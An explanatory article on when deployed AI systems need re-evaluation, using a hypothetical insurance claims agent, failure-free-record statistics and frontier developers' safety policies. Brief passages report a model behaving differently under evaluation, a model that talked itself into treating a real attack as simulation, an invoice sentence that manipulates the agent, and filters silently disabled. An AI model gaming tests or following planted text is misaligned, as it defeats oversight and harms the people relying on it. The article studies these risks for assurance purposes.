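# What should trigger re-evaluation of an AI system that appears to keep working correctly

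## How can an AI system become unsafe while it seems to work?

Re-evaluation of an AI system means testing it again after release and deciding again whether its risks are acceptable. Developers commonly test a system before release, but its model, tools, users and surroundings can all change over the months or years it then runs. If it fails in public, somebody investigates. A system that keeps completing tasks without complaints is a harder case, because it may still have a *latent risk*, which is a fault or dangerous ability that the operator (the organisation that runs the system) has not yet seen any sign of. Testing takes money and expert time, so operators need a rule for when to repeat it. A *trigger* is an event, date or measurement that obliges someone to re-evaluate.

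Monitoring a system means watching it in use, for example by tracking how long it takes, how often it crashes and how many people complain. Evaluating it means giving it chosen tasks and grading the results to find out what it can do and where it goes wrong. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitoring" for any measurement after release, including evaluation. The narrower sense is worth keeping because a dashboard can run for a year without anyone making a decision, whereas re-evaluation requires someone with the power to withdraw the system to look at fresh results and decide whether to accept the risks again.

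### The layers of a deployed system

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI agent to handle 20,000 claims a month. The agent runs on a language model that an outside company hosts. It keeps notes from earlier cases in a memory and has three tools, which search the policy documents and the claimant's file, look up repair prices in a supplier's database, and make payments. It pays claims of up to $2,000 without human approval. For larger claims, it writes a recommendation that a human claims handler must approve. The insurer monitors the time per case, the average payment, the number of complaints and how often handlers overrule the agent.

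*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that AI systems rarely consist of a single model. Even this modest agent has six layers that different people control.

| Layer | In the claims agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the numbers that training produced | The hosted language model | The model's developer |
| Serving software: numerical precision, safety filters, routing between models | The host's servers | The developer or the hosting company |
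| Harness: the software around the model, such as its system prompt, tools, memory and context handling | Standing instructions, memory, three tools | The insurer, its software suppliers, and the agent itself when it writes to memory |
| Data sources | Policy documents, claim files, repair prices | The insurer and the price supplier |
| Users | Claimants and claims handlers | The users themselves, and the insurer when it admits new ones |
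| Surroundings | Courts, repair markets, weather, fraudsters | Nobody the insurer can instruct |

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the harness as the system that enables a model to act as an agent, so anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and model together. (An *evaluation harness* is different software, which runs tests and grades them.) The serving layer can also change a system's behaviour. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note that Microsoft's Azure service filters the content of OpenAI's GPT-5 models by default, while OpenAI's own programming interface does not, so customers of the two services get different behaviour from the same underlying model. They also observe that governance frameworks apply mostly to the model, while many changes after release happen in the software around it.

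### What an approval rests on

The *approval case* is the operator's written reasons for accepting a system's risks, along with the assumptions behind them. For the claims agent, it might be a four-page memo in which the insurer reports that it ran the agent on 1,000 past claims in January, that the agent reached the right decision on 970, and that handlers would check expensive claims anyway.

The most formal version is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces it to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Under the definition it uses, a safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for calling a system safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the method for the most capable models and likewise limits the claim to being safe enough in a given operational context. If the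 application or environment changes, the argument no longer covers the system, even if everything in it was true when it was signed.

Safety engineers have long known this, and they maintain the safety case until they retire the machine. Feakins and colleagues complain that much of the AI literature borrowed the term without the practice of maintaining it, and treats the safety case mainly as a justification for release. The complaint seems fair, but maintaining a safety case also requires some way of noticing when it is no longer correct. Engineers of autonomous vehicles contrast the "world as imagined" in the safety case with the "world as observed" on the road. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the standard UL 4600 requires them to collect indicators of possible violations of the case's claims. *CUBICS* (2026) observes that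 such monitors typically report whether a constraint held, but don't estimate how likely a failure has become. They also check only the assumptions that somebody thought to write down.

### Five ways an approval expires

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says that "a deployment claim can lapse without an obvious failure". The paper is about robots, and the causes it lists include firmware updates, recalibrated sensors, new users and newly discovered hazards. For AI systems in general, there are five causes: the system changed, its use changed, the world its answers describe changed, outsiders learned to get more out of it, or the original test was wrong.

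A change to the system is the most familiar cause, but operators can miss even this. From May 2024 onwards, customers of the Chinese developer DeepSeek could call a model by the name "deepseek-chat". Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months. Customers could have followed the changes through DeepSeek's published notes, but would have seen no difference in their own code. None of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on offer was the one in the safety report. An operator's own release log may not account for every change in performance either. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployed agent whose performance also changed outside its recorded releases.

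Suppose the host of the claims agent's model points the model's name to a newer version, which tends to pay a claim before searching for earlier claims on the same damage. Usually there is no earlier claim, so the result is the same. But if one claim in 500 is a duplicate, the insurer makes 40 wrong payments a month. If these are of average size, they add roughly 0.2% to the total it pays out, and the people who are paid twice don't complain.

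Freezing the model would solve only part of the problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that an evaluation of a model with fixed weights stays valid until the next update, because the model tested is the model deployed. Under *continual learning*, the weights change with every conversation, so the evaluation gradually comes to describe a model that no longer exists. The essay treats memory and document retrieval differently because an operator can delete a bad document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad pattern from weights. Memory is easier to repair, but someone must first notice the problem, and a misleading note in the claims agent's memory can steer hundreds of later cases before anyone thinks to delete it. The other four causes also require no change to the weights.

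The way people use a system can change even when its components don't. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on how far test results carry over to real work, lists new types of request and a changed review procedure among the events that reopen an evaluation. The insurer's memo assumed that handlers would check payments above $2,000. In January, they spent several minutes checking each one. By June, after thousands of sensible recommendations from the agent, they were signing within seconds. They overruled the agent less often, which looked on the dashboard like an improvement in the agent even though the insurer had lost a safeguard.

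A system can also become unsafe when the rules it relies on change and nobody updates it. Suppose a court rules in April that standard home policies must cover a kind of water damage that insurers used to exclude. The agent's policy documents still contain the old interpretation, so it wrongly refuses perhaps 60 claims a month, or 0.3% of its cases. The refusals are polite and cite the right clause number, and each would be marked correct by the standard of the January test. Some claimants will object, but many may believe the refusal letter and not complain.

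Outsiders may also learn to do more with a system over time. Test results depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. If a team of experts fails to make a model do something harmful, they have learned only that their methods failed in the time they had. Someone with a better method or more patience may succeed next month with the same model. The January result was a lower bound on what the system can do, but it was used in the approval case as an upper bound. With the claims agent, a repair shop might discover that a certain sentence in the small print of an invoice leads the agent to treat the damage as already inspected, and then tell other shops. Their files would look unusually complete, and the agent would close them faster than average.

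Finally, the original test may have been flawed, so that the approval was never justified. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting evaluations, names two problems that should make people reconsider a test: *saturation*, when models score so high that the test no longer separates them, and *contamination*, when test questions have leaked into training data. As an example of saturation, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was less confident than before in its risk assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Results may also mislead because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. A model that becomes more cautious under formal, systematic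 questioning can pass a test made of such questions even if it is less cautious in ordinary use.

Assessors can miss a danger because they forget part of the system, even when their tests are fine. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one case. From May 2025 Anthropic ran filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. On the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate them, a setting intended for internal use switched the filters off. It also switched off the logging, so the records that reviewers would have consulted didn't show that the protection was missing. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 rated the danger "very low" without considering those platforms, and the company has since corrected that rating to "low".

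The gap apparently did little harm. Anthropic had a model screen every message that people sent during the period. Staff then read the 62 flagged conversations that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor deliberate attack exercises, plus a random sample of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the gap lasted eleven months, and Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems had become more likely. The *detection delay*, the time between when a fault starts and when someone recognises it, was unrelated to how severe the fault could have been.

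The insurer tested its claims agent in January against past decisions by human handlers, who had undervalued older cars for years. The agent undervalues them too, and the test counted each matching decision as correct. Part of the agent's 97% score therefore comes from errors it shares with the handlers.

### What can prompt a new evaluation

Organisations have four established ways of deciding when to look again.

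- A *failure-triggered review* is a re-evaluation after an incident, near miss or complaint. The insurer would start one if a claimant took a refusal to court.
- A *time-triggered review* comes at fixed intervals, whatever has happened. Timing and frequency of evaluations are a standard item in AI developers' safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.
- An *update-triggered review* follows a change to the model or to something around it. It need not start from zero: *When benchmark inferences do not compose* proposes reopening only those parts of an evaluation whose object, conditions or assumptions the update has altered.
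- A *drift-triggered review* begins when measured inputs, outputs or performance have moved away from a reference, for instance when the share of water-damage claims doubles compared with January.

The fifth trigger is new knowledge about a system that has not changed. Someone may publish an attack, find a mistake in an old test, or report an accident with a similar system. The deployed system's measurements won't reflect this new knowledge, but it can invalidate a reason the system was approved.

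In April 2026, one of Anthropic's models did something during an evaluation that the company missed for about three months. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, gives the dates, which come from the company's reply to earlier questions. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. One transcript showed that its model Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a certain package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Casar's office complains that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates can't prove that, but the transcripts had been available since April, and the review began only after OpenAI's disclosure.

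## How much does a long record without failures prove?

Suppose the claims agent has now run for three months. In 60,000 cases, nobody has found a serious error, which the insurer defines as a wrong decision that costs a customer or the company more than $1,000. The managers want to know whether they can postpone the next evaluation. Statisticians have exact methods for calculating how much such a record proves, and it proves less than most people expect.

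### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the agent makes a serious error in a case. If the cases are independent, the probability of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean record is very unlikely if p is high, so it is evidence against a high p. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would give the record less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the largest p not ruled out is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

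For the claims agent, 3/60,000 is one in 20,000, and the agent handles 20,000 cases a month. Three months without a serious error are therefore still consistent with an average of one a month. The January test covered only 1,000 cases, so even if none of its 30 wrong decisions was serious, it could only have ruled out a rate above 60 serious errors a month.

However, the insurer has counted only the errors that somebody noticed. If people notice one serious error in ten, the 60,000 cases provide only as much evidence as 6,000 would, and the upper bound rises to ten serious errors a month. The table shows how likely the insurer would be to see no serious errors in three months, depending on how often the agent makes them.

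| Serious errors the agent really makes | Chance of a clean record if people notice every error | Chance if they notice one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a month | practically zero | 5% |
| 2 a month | 0.2% | 55% |
| 1 a month | 5% | 74% |
| 1 in three months | 37% | 90% |
| 1 a year | 78% | 98% |
| 1 in ten years | 98% | 99.8% |

The record is strong evidence that the agent does not make ten visible errors a month, but it hardly distinguishes an error every year from an error every decade. That difference would matter a great deal to the insurer if the error were a leak of every customer's file. To show with 95% confidence that such leaks happen less than once in ten years, the insurer would need 7.2 million cases without a leak, which would take the agent thirty years.

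### The chance of another clean period

The 95% in the rule of three describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that the agent is safe, which also depends on what one believed before seeing the record. Bayesian methods make that earlier belief, the *prior*, explicit. Suppose the insurer initially treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a *uniform prior*). After n clean cases, the probability density of an error rate p is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, which is concentrated near zero. If p were known, the next m cases would all go well with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. Averaging this over the density gives the insurer's probability that the next m cases all go well, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

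After 60,000 clean cases, the agent therefore has a 75% chance of another clean month, a 50% chance of another three and a 20% chance of a clean year. A longer record raises the chance of a clean run over any fixed period, but the chance of going equally long again without a failure stays at about 50%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. They considered requirements such as the one for civil aircraft, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. To have even odds that the software will run for a billion hours without failure, an engineer with no prior belief about it would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

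A more optimistic prior gives a higher estimate of reliability, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini considered an engineer who has seen software run for a thousand hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the engineer can conclude this only if they already believed before the test that the chance was 46%.

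The claims agent's managers might likewise begin by thinking it equally likely that the agent never makes serious errors and that it makes one in every 60,000 cases. A perfect agent would certainly have produced the clean record, while the flawed one would have had a 37% chance of doing so. The managers' confidence that the agent is perfect should therefore rise from 50% to 73%. If the alternative is one error in 600,000 cases, it should rise only to about 52%. The first few clean cases ruled out very high error rates, so it matters little that a uniform prior treats a 90% error rate as plausible, even though nobody would deploy an agent that might well be that bad. People can still disagree about very low rates, and the record can't settle that disagreement.

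The same analysis applies to a developer's history. With m = 1, the formula becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2), which Littlewood and Strigini used to examine the argument that a product is trustworthy because the same methods worked before. If a developer's last five models were all safe, an assessor with no other information should give the sixth a 6/7 chance (about 86%) of being safe.

### Old evidence about a changed agent

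Both calculations assume that all cases, past and future, come from the same system in the same conditions. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), which examines logs of agents doing telecom tasks, treats a new model, prompt or tool set as a new deployment. If the insurer rewrote the agent's instructions after two months, only the last 20,000 cases would count, and the bound would rise to three serious errors a month. If changes to memory also counted, the agent might become a new deployment after every case.

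That would be too strict, because a reworded greeting is a poor reason to discard 40,000 cases. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a compromise for autonomous vehicles that move from one setting to another. In its example, an assessor has seen 200 failure-free driving scenarios in the new setting and is 90% confident that the vehicle is no more likely to fail there than in the old one. Without any evidence from the old setting, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the vehicle is reliable enough. A thousand failure-free scenarios from the old setting raise this to about 89.9%, after which it levels off. This limit depends on the assessor's initial beliefs, including how sure they are that the new setting is no worse. So if the insurer has doubts about a new model, an even longer record with the old model won't remove them.

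Conditions can also change while an agent stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others, because people use it differently. If the insurer's agent handles claims for burst pipes and stolen bicycles all spring without a failure, that is little evidence of how it will handle claims from the first big flood.

### Errors that come in clusters

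Claims are rarely independent. One hailstorm produces hundreds of similar claims, and if the agent misreads the policy wording for one, it will probably misread it for the others. As an extreme case, suppose claims come in batches of 100 and the agent gets each batch entirely right or entirely wrong. Sixty thousand clean cases are then only 600 independent trials, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is one bad batch in 200. The agent handles 200 batches a month, so the record is still consistent with an average of one bad batch a month, which would contain 100 serious errors.

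*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why software failures cluster. The software may receive a run of similar difficult inputs, or an initial failure may corrupt its internal state and make the next one more likely. A misleading note in the claims agent's memory would also make further failures more likely by corrupting its state.

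Salako and Zhao then consider an assessor who starts out 75% confident that the software fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to establish that it fails on at most one in 10,000. If the assessor assumes that failures are independent of one another, every success adds confidence. If the assessor gives some weight to the possibility that failures cluster, confidence rises for a while and then falls as the perfect record gets longer, because a very long perfect record may mean that the cases were unusually easy or that failures went undetected. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, since it finds the least confidence that the assessor's stated beliefs can justify. The decline also disappears if the assessor has reason to think the software might contain no faults at all, though few people would believe that of a language model. Salako and Zhao also find that, in some situations,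 a record with a few isolated failures justifies more confidence than a perfect one.

There is direct evidence that language models' errors cluster. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and in every family they could solve each variant at least once in four tries. But when a model had to get all four variants right on every try, the average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%).

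A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get sixteen answers in a row right (four variants, four attempts each) only about 61% of the time. The best models did considerably better, which suggests that their errors are concentrated in a minority of families. Errors on images made up 73% of the total. An operator whose users seldom ask about images could therefore see no failures for a long time, then see some soon after users start uploading photographs.

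These percentages don't estimate everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and they tested single answers rather than long tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that a model with such scores can still fail most multi-step tasks. If each step independently succeeds 97% of the time, a 23-step task has about even odds of success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as separate from capability and recommends measuring it independently, so an operator can't assume that a more capable model will be more consistent.

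Attempts can also build on one another. To find out whether an agent could carry out a dangerous task, testers often divide the task into steps and start the agent at each step in turn. If it fails every time, the result is what *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls a clean sheet. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails ten attempts at each. The testers want to be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The clean sheet supports that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

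An agent that starts over after each failure needs four successes in a row, whereas an agent that keeps its progress needs only four in total. If each step succeeds with a small probability p, the chance of finishing within B attempts is about Bp⁴ for the agent that starts over and about (Bp)⁴/24 for the agent that keeps its progress. With 100 attempts, keeping progress makes success roughly 40,000 times as likely. A fraudster gains the same advantage by saving the documents that got past one of the claims agent's checks and then working on the next check.

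### Errors that nobody records

After the update described earlier, the claims agent paid 40 duplicate claims a month and nobody complained. If a quarter of these were for more than $1,000, the agent would make 30 serious errors in three months while its record showed none. That is ten times the bound from the rule of three, which would have been calculated correctly from an incorrect count of zero.

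Running more tests doesn't solve this. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back after twenty years, reported that fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt had shifted to questions such as whether the *test oracle*, the means of deciding if an answer is right, can be trusted. Even ten million synthetic claims wouldn't reveal that the claims agent undervalues older cars if the insurer graded its decisions by the January standard.

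Some decisions also hide the evidence that would show they were wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that can stop an autonomous vehicle from making a planned manoeuvre. When the monitor intervenes and nothing bad happens, nobody can see directly whether the intervention was necessary. The claims agent's refusals have the same problem, since the log records that the agent refused to pay but not whether the insurer owed the money.

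A log that records failures may still leave out what kind they were. The vehicle's monitor can fail by stopping a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. Salako and Muhammad show that a log that doesn't separate the two can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. The definition of failure also matters. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected incidents by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability, and repeats the calculation under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds any failure to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. An operator who reports "no failures" should say which kinds it looked for.

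### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A success/failure record doesn't show how close each success came to being a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to use this information. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so a question it answers safely today might still produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the question's *elicitation probability*. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same question or, for a specific harmful answer, by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

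Much of the risk often comes from a few of the worst questions, and a larger sample is likely to contain worse ones. To predict how much worse, the researchers convert each question's elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and find the fraction of questions that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this fraction falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the small sample, then extend it to the number of questions they expect after release.

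They tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, including samples of only 100 questions, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

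If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten in either direction, one in 10,000 could mean anything from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. That range is wide, but the forecast is still an improvement on a clean record of 900 answers, which can't distinguish between any of those rates. The main weakness is that Jones and colleagues drew the small and large samples from the same source, and didn't test what happens when users change their questions or attackers adapt. Someone also has to decide in advance which behaviour to look for.

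They also suggest using the method after release, to forecast how much longer a system can run at low risk. The insurer could take 1,000 recent claims, disable the payment tool and run the agent on each claim 100 times. If it finds claims where the agent would have made a duplicate payment in three of the 100 runs, it has a reason to re-evaluate the agent, even though the agent's official record is still clean. The 100,000 runs would equal five months of normal work, and the insurer would need a reliable way to recognise a duplicate payment.

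### What a clean record does rule out

Operating experience can still be useful evidence. Littlewood and Strigini cited the telephone switches of the American Bell system, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Many of these switches were in use, and people notice quickly when a telephone network stops working, so the record was good evidence about ordinary breakdowns. In their 2011 retrospective, they also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its operator can collect. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) also concludes that Bayesian methods can provide enough confidence when the requirements are not extreme.

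Showing that a failure is rare enough can take a very long record, as autonomous vehicles illustrate. Salako and Zhao use a figure of about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal event to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles by the time *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* appeared in 2020. Even with no fatalities, that distance would have shown only, at the same confidence, that the rate was below about 14 times the human rate. It would have been ample, though, for showing that the cars hit something less than once every thousand miles.

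The claims agent's record best supports conclusions about errors that the insurer would almost certainly see. The insurer's accounts record every payment, so the accountants would know if the agent had often paid more than $2,000 without approval. For such errors, the bound of one a month is believable, as long as the agent and its work stay much the same. For a particular type of claim, the bound depends on how many claims of that type the agent has handled. If 600 of the 60,000 claims were flood claims, the record is consistent with a serious error in one flood claim in 200, even if people notice every error.

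For some risks, the record contains no relevant cases. If no repair shop has yet tried the sentence that makes the agent treat damage as already inspected, the 60,000 cases don't test for that failure. They also don't test for a dangerous ability that no user has tried to bring out. The rule of three gives no bound for either risk, because n is zero.

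## When do developers' policies and the law require a new evaluation?

The companies that train the most capable AI models have published rules for retesting them, which apply even if the models haven't failed in use. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023, and METR has since listed twelve. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

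All of these rules are about catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The claims agent's 40 duplicate payments cost the insurer at most $80,000 a month, far below that threshold. The insurer can expect the developer of its hosted model to check whether the model could help someone build a weapon, but it will have to check for duplicate payments itself.

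### The rules side by side

Developers revise their policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, its fifth version in under five months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework on May 28 to explain how its practices fit the new laws.

The most detailed public rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025. Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is binding and has applied since January 1, 2026.

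| Text | After a failure | By the calendar | After an update | When measurements drift | On new knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No separate trigger | Risk Report on all public models every 3–6 months | Separate analysis of a significantly more capable or riskier model | None | The next Risk Report reconsiders some earlier decisions |
| OpenAI | A serious incident can require an updated report | Decision every six months on whether to update | Material change in capabilities | Use that materially increases risk; no numerical limit | Reasonable grounds to doubt the approval |
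| Google DeepMind | Incidents may lead to an updated assessment | Periodic for some models; no stated interval | Full assessment if the gain is material and could undermine the approval | Monitoring may lead to an updated assessment | May test more often if AI progresses faster than expected |
| EU Code | Serious incidents and near misses | Updated report every six months, with three exemptions | Material change, assessed before release | Material change in use; no numerical limit | Better test methods, or doubts about old tests |
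| California | Report to the state | Summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Report on a new or substantially modified model | None | None |

Three older policies use simpler rules. Naver, the South Korean internet company, said in 2024 that it would test its most advanced systems every three months, and sooner if their performance had risen sixfold. Amazon's 2025 policy calls for new tests before any major update that could meaningfully increase a deployed model's abilities. Microsoft's policy, also from 2025, is to screen its models with general benchmarks and examine the strongest ones more closely.

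None of the texts in the table sets a numerical limit for drift. The companies promise to monitor their models and then use their judgment, rather than, for example, to reassess a model if the share of conversations that its filters flag doubles.

Some triggers require new tests, while others require only a new document or a decision about whether to write one. Without new tests, a company can carefully reconsider its approval of a system that seems to work and still rely on test results that were wrong from the start.

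### Anthropic's move from compute to the calendar

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in *effective compute* or six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency of the training methods.

Anthropic uses that ninefold rise as an example of what a year of progress might look like. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes just under eight months, so the six-month limit would usually come first. If progress were twice as fast, a fourfold rise would take less than four months, and the rise in compute would trigger the assessment instead. Unlike a fixed interval, the old rule therefore required more frequent assessments as progress sped up.

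The fourfold rule originally required testers to show that a model was at least a sixfold rise in effective compute away from a dangerous ability. This safety margin was meant to ensure that the model couldn't acquire the ability before the next assessment, which was due after a fourfold rise. But in October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this margin, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. The revised policy dropped the sixfold requirement and kept the fourfold interval, though without a reliable margin nobody could show that the interval was short enough.

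In the same revision, Anthropic extended the time limit from three months to six. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late, and some of those evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

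Version 3 replaced the compute rule with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. It describes the dangers Anthropic considered, the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate.

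Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from automated AI research or from *misalignment* (the model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) in high-stakes settings. The policy doesn't quantify "significantly", so Anthropic decides when either duty applies.

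The new rule has a clear advantage for models that haven't changed, because it requires a new decision on every public model at least twice a year. It may not require anyone to test those models again, though. A Risk Report must include evaluation results for each model it covers, but the policy sets no maximum age for those results. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together.

The reports can lag behind events as well. Each describes the company's models and practices on a date up to 30 days before publication. If two reports come out six months apart and a safeguard stops working the day after the earlier report's cut-off date, the failure might not appear in a report for seven months.

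### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's old policy required stricter safeguards once a model crossed a preset level of ability. One of the two main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for rewriting the policy was that the company's tests couldn't establish whether some models close to a level were above or below it.

The main example was biology, where Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. More frequent testing wouldn't have solved this problem, because the quick tests were no longer informative and laboratory trials took too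 long.

The other reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if it paused to build safeguards while its rivals carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3 no longer contains that commitment.

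Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, describe another argument for the change. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to pay for expensive safeguards or even stop work, which gave the company a reason not to make the finding. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report a high risk and release the model anyway, so it has less to lose from an honest assessment, but the assessment also has less power to stop a release.

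Williams and Freund think that dropping the implied promise to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a worrying Risk Report will alarm the public and governments less than a pause would have. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Still, they came to view the new policy more positively as they studied it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors didn't adopt similar safeguards.

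Their objection to self-assessment seems harder to answer. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version of a report. Version 3 requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if both the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the overall risk.

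Anthropic has since loosened this restriction a little. Since version 3.2 (April 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of any Risk Report. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer checks whether the company produced its reports as promised, but doesn't judge whether their conclusions are right.

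### Google DeepMind's two conditions

Google DeepMind normally fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, though it can exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google DeepMind believes this improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

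Staff check for improvements when they finish a round of post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. They compare the new version with the last fully assessed one, using information such as size and general benchmark scores. They may also run simplified versions of the company's *early warning evaluations*, which are meant to detect when a model is nearing a dangerous level of ability.

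A model can therefore improve a great deal without another full assessment, as long as Google DeepMind believes it is still far below the danger threshold. This is a sensible way to save expert time if the company has judged the distance correctly, but that judgment rests partly on earlier tests. If weak elicitation made the original model look less capable than it was, the next version may also look safely below the threshold, and then nobody will order the full assessment that could reveal the mistake.

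Both conditions concern new versions of a model, but a new harness can make the same version more capable. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by testing models with the supporting software and extra computing power that people will probably use. It may also test more often if the pace of progress suggests that its safety margin is too small. Neither measure requires a new assessment when somebody outside the company builds a much better harness than the testers expected.

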